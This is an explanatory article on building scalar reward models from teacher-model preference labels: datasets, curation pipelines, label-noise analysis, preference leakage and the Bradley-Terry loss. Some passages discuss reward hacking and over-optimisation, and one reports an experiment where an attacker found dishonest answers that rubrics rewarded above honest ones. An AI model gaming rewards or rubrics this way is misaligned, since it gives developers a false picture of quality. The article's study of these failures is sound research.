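# Training scalar reward models on teacher-labelled preferences: data, backbones and failure modes

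## What a scalar reward model is, and who labels its data

A scalar reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number estimating how good the response is. Developers use these scores during post-training, when they turn a model that only continues text into an assistant. Much of what people want from an assistant, such as a clear explanation or a tactful refusal, has no answer key, so somebody has to judge the responses. Training needs far more judgements than anyone can collect one at a time, so developers use a reward model to generalise from the judgements they have to responses nobody has looked at. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although much of the feedback now comes from other language models.

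### One prompt through the pipeline

One prompt in *RewardBench 2*, by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), is a question about what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. A language model produces two responses. One works through the angles and gives the answer "acute scalene". The other contains the claim that 80° is greater than 90° and gives the answer "obtuse". The model that produces the responses is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning for whatever chooses the actions.

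A labeller compares two responses to the same prompt and picks the one it prefers. The labeller can be a person or a language model. A language model in this role is called the teacher. The prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response form a preference pair. GPT-4o was the teacher for about 270,000 pairs in the preference data for Tulu 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2).

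To learn from the pairs, the developer starts with an existing language model, called the backbone. The last layer of a language model normally converts its final hidden state, a list of a few thousand numbers that encodes the text so far, into a score for every token in the vocabulary. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the standard change, which is to replace that layer with a reward head, a linear map from the last token's hidden state to one number. With Llama 3.1 8B as the backbone, the head has 4,096 weights, one for each entry of the hidden state, and the other eight billion or so parameters come from the backbone. Training then pushes the score of each chosen response above that of its rejected partner, using the Bradley-Terry loss, which converts the gap between two scores into a probability of preference. Afterwards the model can score any response in a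 single forward pass.

Backbones differ in how much post-training they have had. A base model has only learned to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains it on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and reinforcement learning (RL) trains it on rewards for its own responses. Tulu 3 8B, which Ai2 built on the Llama 3.1 8B base model, has SFT, DPO and RL checkpoints, and Malik and colleagues trained reward models from each. The three checkpoints belong to one lineage, meaning they share a pretrained model and a post-training recipe.

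The simplest use of the scores is best-of-N sampling, in which the policy produces N responses and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Malik and colleagues tested this with 16 responses per prompt. In the triangle example, one correct answer among the 16 would be enough if the reward model ranked it first. Best-of-N sampling leaves the policy's weights unchanged. A developer can also use the reward model to filter training data, by sampling responses and fine-tuning on only the highest-scoring ones. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses the scores to adjust the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

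Selection and training both move the policy's output away from where it began, and KL divergence measures how far. Suppose a policy is asked for a colour of the rainbow. At first it answers red half the time and green half the time, and after training it answers red 90% of the time and green 10%. The divergence from the starting distribution is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37, where zero would mean no change. Developers often subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward during RL. This penalty keeps the policy near responses like those the reward model learned from, which helps prevent over-optimisation, where the score still rises while true quality falls.

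### From human comparisons to teachers

At first, people supplied the labels. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare short clips of simulated robots and video-game play, fitted a reward model to the answers and used it to train agents. Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to text in 2020, using human comparisons of summaries. In 2022, Anthropic's Constitutional AI used a language model to compare responses for harmlessness, based on a written list of principles, while people still supplied the labels for helpfulness.

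Open datasets labelled by teacher models followed. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, which Cui and colleagues released in 2023, and GPT-4o labelled the Tulu 3 pairs. Some collections mix labels from different sources. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that InternLM2-7B-Reward was trained on more than 2.4 million pairs, some from human annotators and some synthetic.

Labels from a teacher model cost less than human labels, so far more pairs can be labelled. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million preference pairs and trained on a curated 26 million. At one minute per pair, a person would need about 430,000 hours to label those 26 million, or more than two hundred working years. A minute is an underestimate, because the human annotators in that project had to use a search engine for any task that involved fact-checking, and for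 code they had to have a language model run it and then verify the result. Liu and colleagues used this procedure only in the first stage, which accumulated roughly one million pairs, and even there language models did most of the labelling under human guidance. The second stage, with tens of millions of pairs, involved no human annotation.

A reward model for human preferences should predict what people prefer. A teacher's label is already a prediction of that, so the teacher's errors become training targets, and the resulting loss is hard to measure. Liu and colleagues suspect that open reward models had done badly on newer tests partly because their preference datasets were too narrow in scope, carried synthetic labels or lacked strict quality control. They still used a teacher, but they put human-labelled examples into its prompt and held out human-verified pairs to check the resulting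 reward models. When they removed parts of the pipeline in turn, they found that the human annotation mattered.

### How reward models are tested

Ai2's *RewardBench* (2024), the first public benchmark and leaderboard for reward models, consists of preference pairs across chat, safety and reasoning. The reward model scores both responses in a pair and is correct if it gives the better one the higher score. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

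By 2025 the leading scores on RewardBench were above 90. But Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that a rise from about 80 to over 90 did not consistently bring gains on seven newer benchmarks. Of the top 20 models, 16 used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or had highly similar training data.

RewardBench 2 is the successor to RewardBench, and models score about 20 points lower on it. Its 1,865 prompts fall into six domains. For most prompts, the reward model has to rank one right response above three wrong ones, so chance is 25% rather than the 50% expected on pairs. A score of 40% is therefore well above chance, and a hard domain can still separate a weak model from one that is guessing. About 70% of the prompts are unreleased questions that real users put to chatbots, and Malik and colleagues checked their prompts for overlap with twenty widely used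 evaluations.

| Domain | Prompts | Example | What sets the right response apart | Check on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | How Test cricket differs from one-day cricket | No factual slips, even deep in the text | Agreement of two language models |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | An emoji at the end of every sentence | It meets the constraint | A program |
| Math | 183 | The triangle above | A correct answer | Majority vote, then a manual check |
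| Safety | 450 | A guide to building a homemade tattoo gun | Here, a refusal | Rubrics and human annotation |
| Focus | 495 | Reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945 | It answers this question and no neighbouring one | Manual check of the method only |
| Ties | 102 | Name a colour of the rainbow | Any of several correct answers | Manual check |

Ties needs its own scoring because each prompt has several right answers. A reward model does well if every correct answer outscores every incorrect one, and if the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. Suppose red and green are correct and brown is incorrect. Scores of 3.0 for red, 2.5 for green and 0.5 for brown would meet both conditions. If green scored 1.0 instead, the order would still be right but the second condition would fail, and a policy trained on those scores would learn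 to favour "red" more than it learned to favour correct answers.

The final score is an unweighted average over the domains, so the 102 Ties prompts together count as much as the 495 Focus prompts. The factuality labels come from two language models, so teacher-labelled reward models are tested partly on the same kind of judgements they were trained on.

### Generative judges and rewards checked by rule

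A scalar model is no longer the obvious way to get a reward. A rule can sometimes be used instead. For the triangle, a program could compare the final answer with "acute scalene" and return 1 or 0. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL post-training, recommends this wherever the task permits it, because a program gives the same score every time and takes almost no compute, while a learned reward is an approximation whose errors the policy can exploit. According to *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), rule-based rewards have become the dominant choice for mathematical and logical reasoning. But many tasks have no simple rule for checking answers. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the example of a mathematical proof, which can be correct in too many forms for a simple check. Open-ended helpfulness is even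 harder to check with a rule.

The other alternative is a generative judge, a language model that grades or compares responses by writing text, often against a rubric (a list of criteria). Scalar models compare well with these judges on RewardBench 2. In Malik and colleagues' published standings, the scalar Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B led with 84.1, ahead of a 72-billion-parameter judge, LMUnit, at 82.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5. These scores are averages, and Gemini did far better than the Skywork model on math (89.8 against 77.6) but far worse on Focus (80.5 against 98.4). *Skill-RM* (2026) reports the same 84.1 for the Skywork model, above a rubric-based system at 82.3 and two reasoning judges at 71.0 and 70.1, though the markings in its table suggest that at least one system did better. The general-purpose judges in the earlier standings date from 2025, so the comparison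 is weak evidence of how a current frontier model would do.

Leaderboards compare reward models that differ in both data and backbone. *RRC* (2026) instead compares a scalar and a generative reward model trained on the same labelled preferences, both with a Llama 3.2 3B Instruct backbone. The generative model ranked responses significantly better, but it brought only marginal improvements when used to score responses in RL, where the reward was the probability it gave to its preference tokens. *RRC* attributes this to a mismatch of objectives, since RL uses a numerical score, which a scalar model is trained to produce. The test covers only one small backbone, but it shows that better ranking does not necessarily make a model a better source of reward for RL.

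Developers who publish their methods have moved towards judges. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it has dropped scalar reward models. It uses rule-based verifiers and test cases for tasks that are easy to check, and for other tasks the policy itself acts as a generative reward model with rubrics. StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses checkers and verifiers for verifiable tasks and a generative model that compares responses with a fixed reference for the rest. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) similarly describes a rubric-based judge for helpfulness and safety. Z.ai is the exception because the system in *GLM-5* (2026) combines rules and generative judges with outcome reward models, which are learned scorers of whole responses and usually, though not necessarily, have a scalar head. Z.ai reports that the outcome models give low-variance signals and train efficiently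 but are easier to exploit, while the judges are harder to exploit but noisier.

DeepSeek's stated objection to scalar models is that they need extensive human annotation. This objection is much weaker when the labels come from a teacher, so the case against teacher-labelled scalar models has to rest on their exploitability and the quality of their labels. Judges have drawbacks too. *AgentOmnia* (2026) identifies computing generative rewards as a primary bottleneck on throughput in large-scale rubric-based RL. This is to be expected, since a judge has to write out a verdict, while a scalar model needs only one forward pass. Rubrics can also be exploited. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) had eleven models write rubrics for tasks that the available evidence could not settle, then had an attacker look for dishonest answers that the rubrics would reward above an honest one. The attacks succeeded against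 8 to 15% of rubrics from frontier models and 26% of those from the smallest class of models.

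## How a teacher model labels the pairs, and how its errors carry over

To build a teacher-labelled dataset, the developer collects several responses to each prompt and uses the teacher model to judge which are better. These judgements determine which response in each pair is labelled chosen and which is labelled rejected. The reward model is trained only on these pairs, and nothing in them distinguishes the teacher's mistakes from its correct labels.

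### From prompts to pairs

Cui and colleagues built UltraFeedback in 2023 from about 64,000 prompts in six existing datasets. For each prompt, they picked four models at random from a pool of 17 and collected one response from each. The pool ranged from GPT-4 to Alpaca 7B, a small early chat model, so the four responses often differed a lot in quality. GPT-4 then rated every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with written reasons.

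Ai2 followed much the same recipe for the Tulu 3 mix a year later. It took responses from 22 models and added some from its own SFT checkpoint so that some pairs would contain text like the policy's own. GPT-4o rated the responses on the same four qualities, and Ai2 averaged each response's ratings. It used the response with the highest average as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from those with lower averages.

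Suppose the four responses to a prompt have average ratings of 4.5, 4.25, 3.0 and 1.5. The top response could be paired with the one rated 4.25 or the one rated 1.5, and the label would be the same, because a preference pair records only which response won. Converting ratings to pairs can also add errors. In late 2023 the data company Argilla noticed that some UltraFeedback responses with scathing critiques had an overall score of 10, the maximum, so it rebuilt the pairs using each response's average across the four ratings.

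A developer can instead show the teacher two responses at once and ask which is better. Tao, Du and Li (2025) point out in *Limited Preference Data?* that the work grows with the square of the number of responses. Four responses make six pairs, and ten make 45. Ratings avoid this growth, but they are useful only if every labeller keeps to the same scale. Liu and colleagues had both people and language models as labellers, so they chose comparisons, even though ratings had worked better elsewhere.

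A language model comparing two responses may favour whichever comes first, so developers shuffle them before each request. The teacher may still favour the first response, but shuffling makes this equally likely to help either one. This turns a consistent error into a random one, which is far less harmful.

The wording of the teacher's prompt also affects the labels. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick et al., 2026), Gemini 3 Flash picked the better response in about 155,000 pairs. Its prompt listed helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and detail, and, where applicable, creativity. A teacher prompted to consider depth and detail will probably favour longer answers.

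Finally, the developer filters the pairs. Liu and colleagues removed broken entries, duplicates, and any pair that shared 13 consecutive words with a prompt from one of their benchmarks.

### Labels that need no judge

Sometimes the developer knows which response is better from how the responses were produced. For the Focus domain of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues had a language model change a prompt slightly and collected responses to the changed version. Those responses answer a different question, so they can be labelled as worse answers to the original prompt without anyone comparing them. For factuality, they told models to insert subtle errors, but still had language models check the labels. These are test pairs, but the same methods can produce training pairs. In mathematics, a correct final answer can determine the label.

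Labels based on deliberately planted faults are easy to produce and usually right. However, they cover only the faults a developer thought to plant, and a reward model might learn to detect signs that a fault was planted rather than the fault itself.

Tao and colleagues create synthetic pairs without generating text or using a judge. They start from 1,000 labelled pairs, run each response through a language model and keep the final hidden state. A small generative network, called a variational autoencoder, compresses this vector to 16 numbers, adds random noise and expands the result into a new vector. The new vector keeps the original response's label, chosen or rejected. By their theorem, the reward gap in a synthetic pair is at least the gap in the original pair, minus an amount that grows with the noise and the network's reconstruction error. They report that this method produced better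 reward models than text-based augmentation and generated data 18 times faster.

The theorem compares each synthetic pair with its original, so it doesn't protect against a wrong original label, which every copy would repeat.

### The two stages behind Skywork-Reward-V2

The pipeline that produced SynPref-40M, the training data for Skywork-Reward-V2, starts from pairs that already have labels. Liu and colleagues took their 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources, and over 99% contain prompts or responses that a language model wrote. They first tried to collect new responses to the same prompts but lacked the resources to do it at scale, so they had to work out which existing labels to trust.

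Stage 1 began with 80,000 pairs. Language models described each pair by its task category, how objective and how controversial the preference was, and what the user seemed to want. They also wrote a guideline for judging each pair. Human annotators then corrected these notes and labelled some of the pairs. They could use tools but made the final decision themselves. A pair was discarded if the annotator couldn't tell which response was better. Liu and colleagues call the human-verified labels gold and the labels from language models silver.

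They then ran the following loop eight times:

1. Train a reward model on the silver labels and test it on the gold ones.
2. For each gold pair, take the probability *p* that the reward model gives to the correct label, and retrieve similar pairs from the unverified pool. If the model got the gold pair wrong, retrieve eight. If it got the pair right, retrieve 8 × (1 − *p*), rounded up. A hesitant 0.6 brings in four new pairs, and a confident 0.9 brings in one.
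3. Have a group of language models label the new pairs. The prompt includes up to eight similar gold pairs, so the teachers can see how people decided comparable cases. Each model answers several times, and the pipeline combines the answers within each model and then across models.
4. Add the new labels to the silver set, and any new human labels to the gold set.

The loop concentrates labelling where the reward model is weakest. It also applies each human decision to several neighbouring pairs, which is why a fairly small gold set could have such a large effect.

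Stage 2 sorted the remaining pairs automatically, using the best reward model from Stage 1 and another trained only on human-verified (gold) pairs. If the best Stage 1 model's prediction matched a pair's existing label, the pair could stay without relabelling. Otherwise, the language models judged the pair again with gold examples in the prompt. A further check kept a pair only if its label matched the prediction of the gold-trained model and that of either the best Stage 1 model or the language models. About 5 million pairs passed this check without any new labelling.

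Curation kept 26 million pairs and discarded 14 million. Liu and colleagues also tried swapping the chosen and rejected responses in discarded pairs and adding those pairs to the training data. The resulting experimental model beat their main 8B model on all seven benchmarks.

A filter made of models could just keep the pairs whose labels match those models' own preferences. To check this, Liu and colleagues showed people a random sample of the filter's decisions. The people agreed with 86% of the labels it had kept and 92% of those it had flipped. When two older Skywork reward models did the filtering instead, people agreed with only 71% of the kept labels and 60% of the flipped ones.

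Humans annotated only a small part of the dataset, but the work was still slow. The team produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 pairs, at 10 to 70 cents each. Liu and colleagues say only that fewer than 500,000 pairs were human-verified, which is under 2% of the final set.

### Which parts of the pipeline mattered

Liu and colleagues tested the pipeline on an early version of the data with 16 million pairs. They trained a new reward model after each round of Stage 1 and averaged its benchmark scores.

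| Treatment of the pairs | Seed data | After 4 rounds | After 8 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtering by language models and a reward model | 71.0 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| The same, plus flipped rejects | 70.5 | 72.0 | 74.5 |
| Filtering with human guidance | 71.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| The same, plus flipped rejects | 73.0 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

Extra data helped very little without curation. Adding 12 million raw pairs from Stage 2 did not make the reward model better than the one trained on the seed data. But an 8B reward model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs, or 1.8% of the mixture, outperformed the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

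In the table, flipping the rejected labels added 4 points with human guidance and almost nothing without it. Flipping helps only if the rejected labels are wrong, so the unguided filter probably rejected many correct labels along with the wrong ones.

Liu and colleagues also tested the parts of one round separately. Curation by language models alone raised the score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Adding similar gold examples to the prompt raised it by a further 0.9 points. Human curation raised it by 2.3 points over the seed model.

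In another experiment, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score from 71.0 to 71.4, a gain smaller than the 0.6-point spread between the data subsets themselves. The score was 72.1 when annotators also had the notes from the language models, and 74.2 with the full protocol, which included search engines and frontier models. Unaided annotators were therefore not much more useful than an unaided language model. The experiments are evidence for using people who check facts with good tools, but only weak evidence for relying on human judgement alone.

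These comparisons cover one round of Stage 1, because rerunning the whole pipeline was not feasible. Liu and colleagues also say that cost kept them from using the latest reasoning models at scale, and a stronger teacher might need less guidance than theirs did.

### What a wrong label does to the scores

The effect of a labelling error depends on whether it is random. Suppose response A truly beats response B with probability *p*, and a fraction *e* of all labels then flip at random. A can end up as the chosen response in two ways. The true label is A and survives, or the true label is B and flips. Adding the two probabilities gives

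observed preference = (1 − *e*)*p* + *e*(1 − *p*) = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*

With *e* = 0.2 and *p* = 0.9, the observed preference for A is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74, which is above one half, so A still ranks above B. Any error rate below 50% preserves the order, because it multiplies the preference's difference from one half by 1 − 2*e*, which is positive. At 50% the labels carry no information about the preference, and above 50% the order reverses.

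Label errors shrink the score gap between responses. If the teacher flips 20% of labels at random, a true preference of 0.9 appears in the data as 0.74. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this reduces the gap from ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, to 1.05. No observed preference can exceed 0.8 at this error rate, so the gap can't exceed 1.39, however bad the rejected response is. This hardly matters for best-of-N, which uses only the order of the scores, but in reinforcement learning it weakens the reward relative to the KL penalty.

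Random flips also make the labels harder to fit. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time. Bradley-Terry score gaps add up, so the gap between A and C should be 4.39. After the flips, the gaps that match the labels are 1.05 between A and B, 1.05 between B and C, and 1.34 between A and C, which is less than the 2.09 that the first two add up to. No three scores can match all of these gaps, so training settles on a compromise that still ranks A, B and C in the right order.

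More data makes up for random errors. If the teacher mislabels a fraction *e* of pairs at random, the signal in each label falls to 1 − 2*e* times its original strength, so the developer needs roughly 1/(1 − 2*e*)² times as many pairs to judge a close comparison with the same confidence. For *e* = 0.2 this is a factor of about 2.8, which is affordable when the labels come from a teacher.

A consistent error behaves differently because it can reverse the order of two responses. Suppose the teacher judges quality correctly but adds 0.8 to the score gap in favour of any response that is 100 words longer than its rival. If the longer response is slightly worse, with a true gap of −0.5, it should win 38% of the time. The teacher's bias raises the gap to +0.3, so the longer response wins 57% of the time. Ten times as many labels would only make the reward model learn this wrong order more reliably,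 because the labels do favour the longer response.

Driss and colleagues prove a version of this for linear regression. In their setting, the correct answer depends on one feature, and half of the training labels contain an error of size δ whose sign follows a second, irrelevant feature. As the number of examples grows without limit, the fitted model gives the irrelevant feature a weight of about 0.4δ instead of the correct zero. Fine-tuning on a small set of correct examples reduces the model's error but cannot remove it. Using the same examples to filter the training data reduces it to zero.

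The result applies to linear regression, not reward models, and assumes a perfect search over all subsets of the data, which is infeasible. Still, the Skywork pipeline uses its gold labels in a similar way, since much of their value came from helping to decide which other labels to trust.

### How often teachers and people agree

Driss and colleagues compared Gemini 3 Flash's choices with human votes from Arena, a website where people pick the better of two chatbot responses. They removed ties and kept 155,577 single-turn comparisons. The model picked the same winner as the human voter 68.1% of the time.

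The teacher was not necessarily wrong in the other 32% of cases, because voters make mistakes too. Suppose the voter and the teacher are each right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Even a perfect teacher would agree with these voters only 80% of the time. We therefore can't tell from the agreement rate alone how much of the disagreement comes from the teacher's mistakes and how much from the voters', or whether the teacher's mistakes are random.

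Training on the labels is more informative. Driss and colleagues trained reward models with a small backbone, Qwen2.5 0.5B Instruct, on 45,000 human labels, on 110,000 Gemini labels and on the two sets combined. They tested the models on held-out Arena votes on expert-level prompts. The human labels gave the lowest loss, although there were fewer than half as many of them as Gemini labels. The combined set did better than the Gemini labels alone.

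These results changed when Driss and colleagues weighted each training pair separately. They learned the weights by computing how a small change in each would affect the finished reward model's loss on 3,000 trusted expert-level votes. With weights, the Gemini-labelled model came much closer to the human-labelled one, and the mixture beat both. So the teacher's labels held useful information about human preferences, but extracting it required some human votes.

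The comparison somewhat favours the human labels, because the test votes come from the same website. There are also only 547 test votes. Part of the gap may be due to overconfidence, since the comparison measures loss rather than accuracy. Suppose people split 70 to 30 on a pair and the teacher always sides with the majority. A reward model trained on the teacher's labels might predict 95%. It would rank the pair correctly, but its average loss on the human votes would be 0.93, compared with 0.61 for a model that predicts 70% and 0.69 for a coin toss.

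Liu and colleagues measured agreement with their gold labels instead. Language models without guidance matched 75% of the labels on objective pairs and 63% on subjective ones. People without tools matched 81% and 76%, and language models with human curation and retrieved gold examples matched 93% and 84%. The last result is somewhat inflated, since the examples in the prompt came from the same gold set and the same annotation protocol, but it is consistent with the gains from guidance in training.

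They also trained a separate reward model on each of the popular open datasets. PPE Preference, in the table below, tests whether a reward model can predict about 16,000 human votes from Arena, then called Chatbot Arena.

| Training pairs | Labeller | PPE Preference | RewardBench 2 | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 64.4 | 64.7 | 68.8 |
| Tulu 3 mix for the 8B model | GPT-4o | 63.9 | 64.8 | 68.7 |
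| HelpSteer3 | Hired annotators | 65.5 | 65.9 | 68.2 |
| Arena votes (100k release) | Users of the site | 69.4 | 52.2 | 61.7 |
| All open datasets combined | Mixed | 65.5 | 65.8 | 68.9 |

Reward models trained on the teacher-labelled sets do about as well as those trained on hired annotators' labels. Arena votes are the best training data for predicting Arena votes, but the worst in the table on five of the other six benchmarks. The datasets differ in their prompts and responses as well as their labels, so this comparison isolates the effect of the labels less well than the one by Driss and colleagues. The averages may also favour the teacher-labelled sets because, as Liu and colleagues note, most of the benchmarks' own labels are synthetic or automatic.

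Combining all the datasets gave an average score of 68.9, below the 69.4 of the best single dataset, a preference mix that Ai2 had made for one of its OLMo 2 models.

Human labels can also mislead consistently. The reward model trained on a set of harmlessness and red-teaming comparisons had the lowest score in the experiment. It picked the response that people preferred in only 41.9% of the PPE Preference pairs, which is worse than guessing. One plausible reason is that the safer answer to a hostile prompt is often a refusal, and people don't like refusals on ordinary prompts. The annotators may still have labelled the pairs accurately for the question they were asked.

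### Preference leakage

A teacher may also prefer text that resembles its own. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a generative judge favours a student model trained on output from that judge or from a related model.

They took 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback and had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer all of them. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each model's responses, then did the same with Qwen 2.5 14B. They compared the resulting students in pairs on Arena-Hard (500 questions) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (805 questions), with each of the three large models judging the comparisons.

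The leakage score compares two judges, each of which taught one student. For each student, it calculates the percentage by which the win rate from the student's own teacher exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates. The score is the mean of these percentages over both students. If each student wins 62% of the time under its own teacher and 38% under the other judge, the average win rate is 50% and the score is 24%.

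For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. For Llama and Gemini, it was 16.4% and 21.9%. For GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero (−0.1% and 1.7%). This may mean that the effect is not universal, or that GPT-4o and Llama prefer similar answers, since the score only captures bias that differs between the two judges.

The effect was stronger when the judge and the teacher were more closely related. With Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pairing, the score was about 20% when the teacher was itself a student of the judge. It was 8.9% when the judge was a different model from the same series as the teacher, and 2.8% when it came from an older series in the same family. The judges couldn't reliably recognise their own students' text, although a small trained classifier told the three students apart 82.4% of the time. When Li and colleagues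 had another model rewrite the responses to neutralise their style, the GPT-4o and Gemini score in that experiment fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Much of the bias seems to come from features of style that a reader would hardly notice.

Li and colleagues studied judges and did not measure scalar reward models, so extending their findings to reward models is an inference, though a natural one. A teacher-labelled reward model learns to reproduce the teacher's choices. If the teacher prefers text in its own style, the reward model should too, and it should then overrate any policy trained on the teacher's output. The conditions for this are common. In UltraFeedback, for example, GPT-4 rated responses from 17 models, including itself.

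The size of the effect is harder to estimate. Most of the leakage in the experiment came from students that imitated the teacher's writing, whereas a reward model learns only from the teacher's preference labels. In the closest condition, the large models only compared pairs of responses, and the students learned from those labels through DPO. The score there was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for imitation. A developer who uses the same teacher to label the training pairs and later to judge the policy would still struggle to detect the problem, because the judge would share the bias.

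### Whether the student can exceed its teacher

A reward model can become more accurate than its labels by averaging out random errors. Suppose a teacher flips 20% of its labels at random. At most 80% of its labels are then correct, but the flips don't change which response is preferred on average, so a reward model trained on enough pairs could rank nearly all of them correctly. Consistent errors don't average out in this way. How much more accurate than its teacher a reward model can become therefore depends on how much of the teacher's error is random, which agreement figures don't measure.

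Liu and colleagues compared their reward models with the combined verdict of all the language models they had used as labellers, which averaged 86.0 over the seven benchmarks. The main 8B reward model nearly matched that at 85.8, and the experimental model also trained on flipped pairs scored 88.6. On an internal test of agreement with people, the main 8B model scored 81.2%, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o and 72.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of its teachers.

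This is good evidence that a small scalar model can outperform the models that labelled its data, but not that teacher labels alone are enough. Liu and colleagues used the gold set to shape the silver labels, choose the best checkpoint and train one of the two filters, so the student had human information that the teachers lacked on their own. When they removed the human guidance, the reward models levelled off at 74 to 75, compared with 83.0 for the guided version. The Gemini-labelled models in the Driss experiment likewise came close to the human-labelled one only after 3,000 human votes were used to set the weights.

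The student's lead also depends on the task. The experimental model beat the combined judge on PPE Preference (79.8 to 75.7) and on RM-Bench (96.0 to 89.0), which tests whether differences in style mislead a reward model. The judge did better on two tests of objective correctness, PPE Correctness (89.6 to 87.2) and JudgeBench (87.8 to 83.4). A plausible reason is that a language model can work through a calculation before it answers, while a scalar reward model must produce its score in a single forward pass.

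## How a reward head is fitted to a backbone

Once the pairs have labels, the developer needs a network that turns a response into a number. The backbone supplies nearly all of this network, and the developer adds one small layer and trains it with a one-line loss function. Most of the practical difficulty lies in the training settings and in details that differ between backbones.

### The change to the network

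The reward head takes the place of the vocabulary layer, the large matrix that turns the final hidden state *h* at each position into a score for every possible next token. In Llama 3.1 8B, *h* has 4,096 entries and the vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so the matrix contains about 525 million weights. The head is only a vector *w* with one weight for each entry of *h*, and the response's score is the sum of the products:

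score = *w* · *h* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*₄₀₉₆*h*₄₀₉₆

The size of the head depends only on the width of the hidden state, so it grows much more slowly than the backbone.

| Backbone | Weights in the reward head | Weights kept from the backbone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 896 | 0.49 billion |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 7.5 billion |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8,192 | 69.5 billion |

Each position in these models can draw only on the text up to that point, so the head reads *h* at the last token, where the network has processed the whole response. Driss and colleagues instead read the score from a special classification token, which must come after the response for the same reason.

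The head usually starts with small random weights, so its first scores are meaningless. Developers usually train the backbone along with the head. Freezing the backbone and training only the head would be quicker, but the head can only take a weighted sum of the values in the hidden state, and the backbone learned to produce those values for predicting the next token.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, used low-rank adaptation (LoRA) to reduce the number of weights they had to train. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix and learns a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices. They set the rank, the width of the thin matrices, to 32. For a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix in Llama 3.2 3B, the two thin matrices together have 2 × 3,072 × 32 = 196,608 weights, about 2% of the 9.4 million in the full matrix.

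### The Bradley-Terry loss

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model of paired comparisons in 1952. Let *c* be the score of the chosen response and *r* the score of the rejected one. The model gives the probability that a labeller prefers the chosen response as

*p* = exp(*c*) / (exp(*c*) + exp(*r*))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(*c*) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−(*c* − *r*))), which is the sigmoid of the gap *c* − *r*. The loss for the pair is the negative logarithm of this probability:

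*L* = −ln *p* = ln(1 + exp(−(*c* − *r*)))

Suppose the chosen response scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.5. The gap is 0.7, so *p* is 0.668 and the loss is 0.403. If the scores were swapped, *p* would be 0.332 and the loss would be 1.103.

To find how the pair changes the network, write *g* for the gap. The slope of the sigmoid is *p*(1 − *p*), so

d*L*/d*g* = −(1/*p*) × *p*(1 − *p*) = −(1 − *p*)

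The gap rises with *c* and falls with *r*. For any weight θ in the network, the chain rule then gives

∂*L*/∂θ = −(1 − *p*) × (∂*c*/∂θ − ∂*r*/∂θ)

Training moves each parameter against this gradient, which raises the chosen score relative to the rejected one. The factor 1 − *p* determines how strongly a pair affects the update. It is 0.332 for the pair above, and would be 0.668 if the two scores were swapped. When the chosen score is already higher by 5, the factor is 0.007 and the pair hardly affects training, but when it is lower by 5, the factor is 0.993. Training therefore concentrates on pairs where the model disagrees with the teacher's label, including those where the model is right and the label is wrong. The weights that Driss and colleagues learned for each pair multiply this factor, so a weight near zero effectively removes a mislabelled pair from training.

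The derivative of a score with respect to the head's weights *w* is *h*, so the update is a multiple of the difference between the two hidden states. For example, if a toy backbone produces the hidden states (2, 1) for the chosen response and (1, 1) for the rejected one, a head of (0.7, −0.2) gives them scores of 1.2 and 0.5. With a step size of 0.1, the first weight rises by 0.1 × 0.332 × (2 − 1), to 0.733. The second weight stays the same because the second entry is 1 in both hidden states. The new scores are 1.266 and 0.533. Both have risen, but the loss depends only on the gap between them, which has grown from 0.700 to 0.733.

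### Why the scores have no zero point

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores in a pair, so adding 100 to both leaves it unchanged. The added constant can differ from prompt to prompt, because the loss never compares responses to different prompts. A response that scores 3.0 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than one that scores 1.0 on another. A constant term in the head would receive no gradient, since it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

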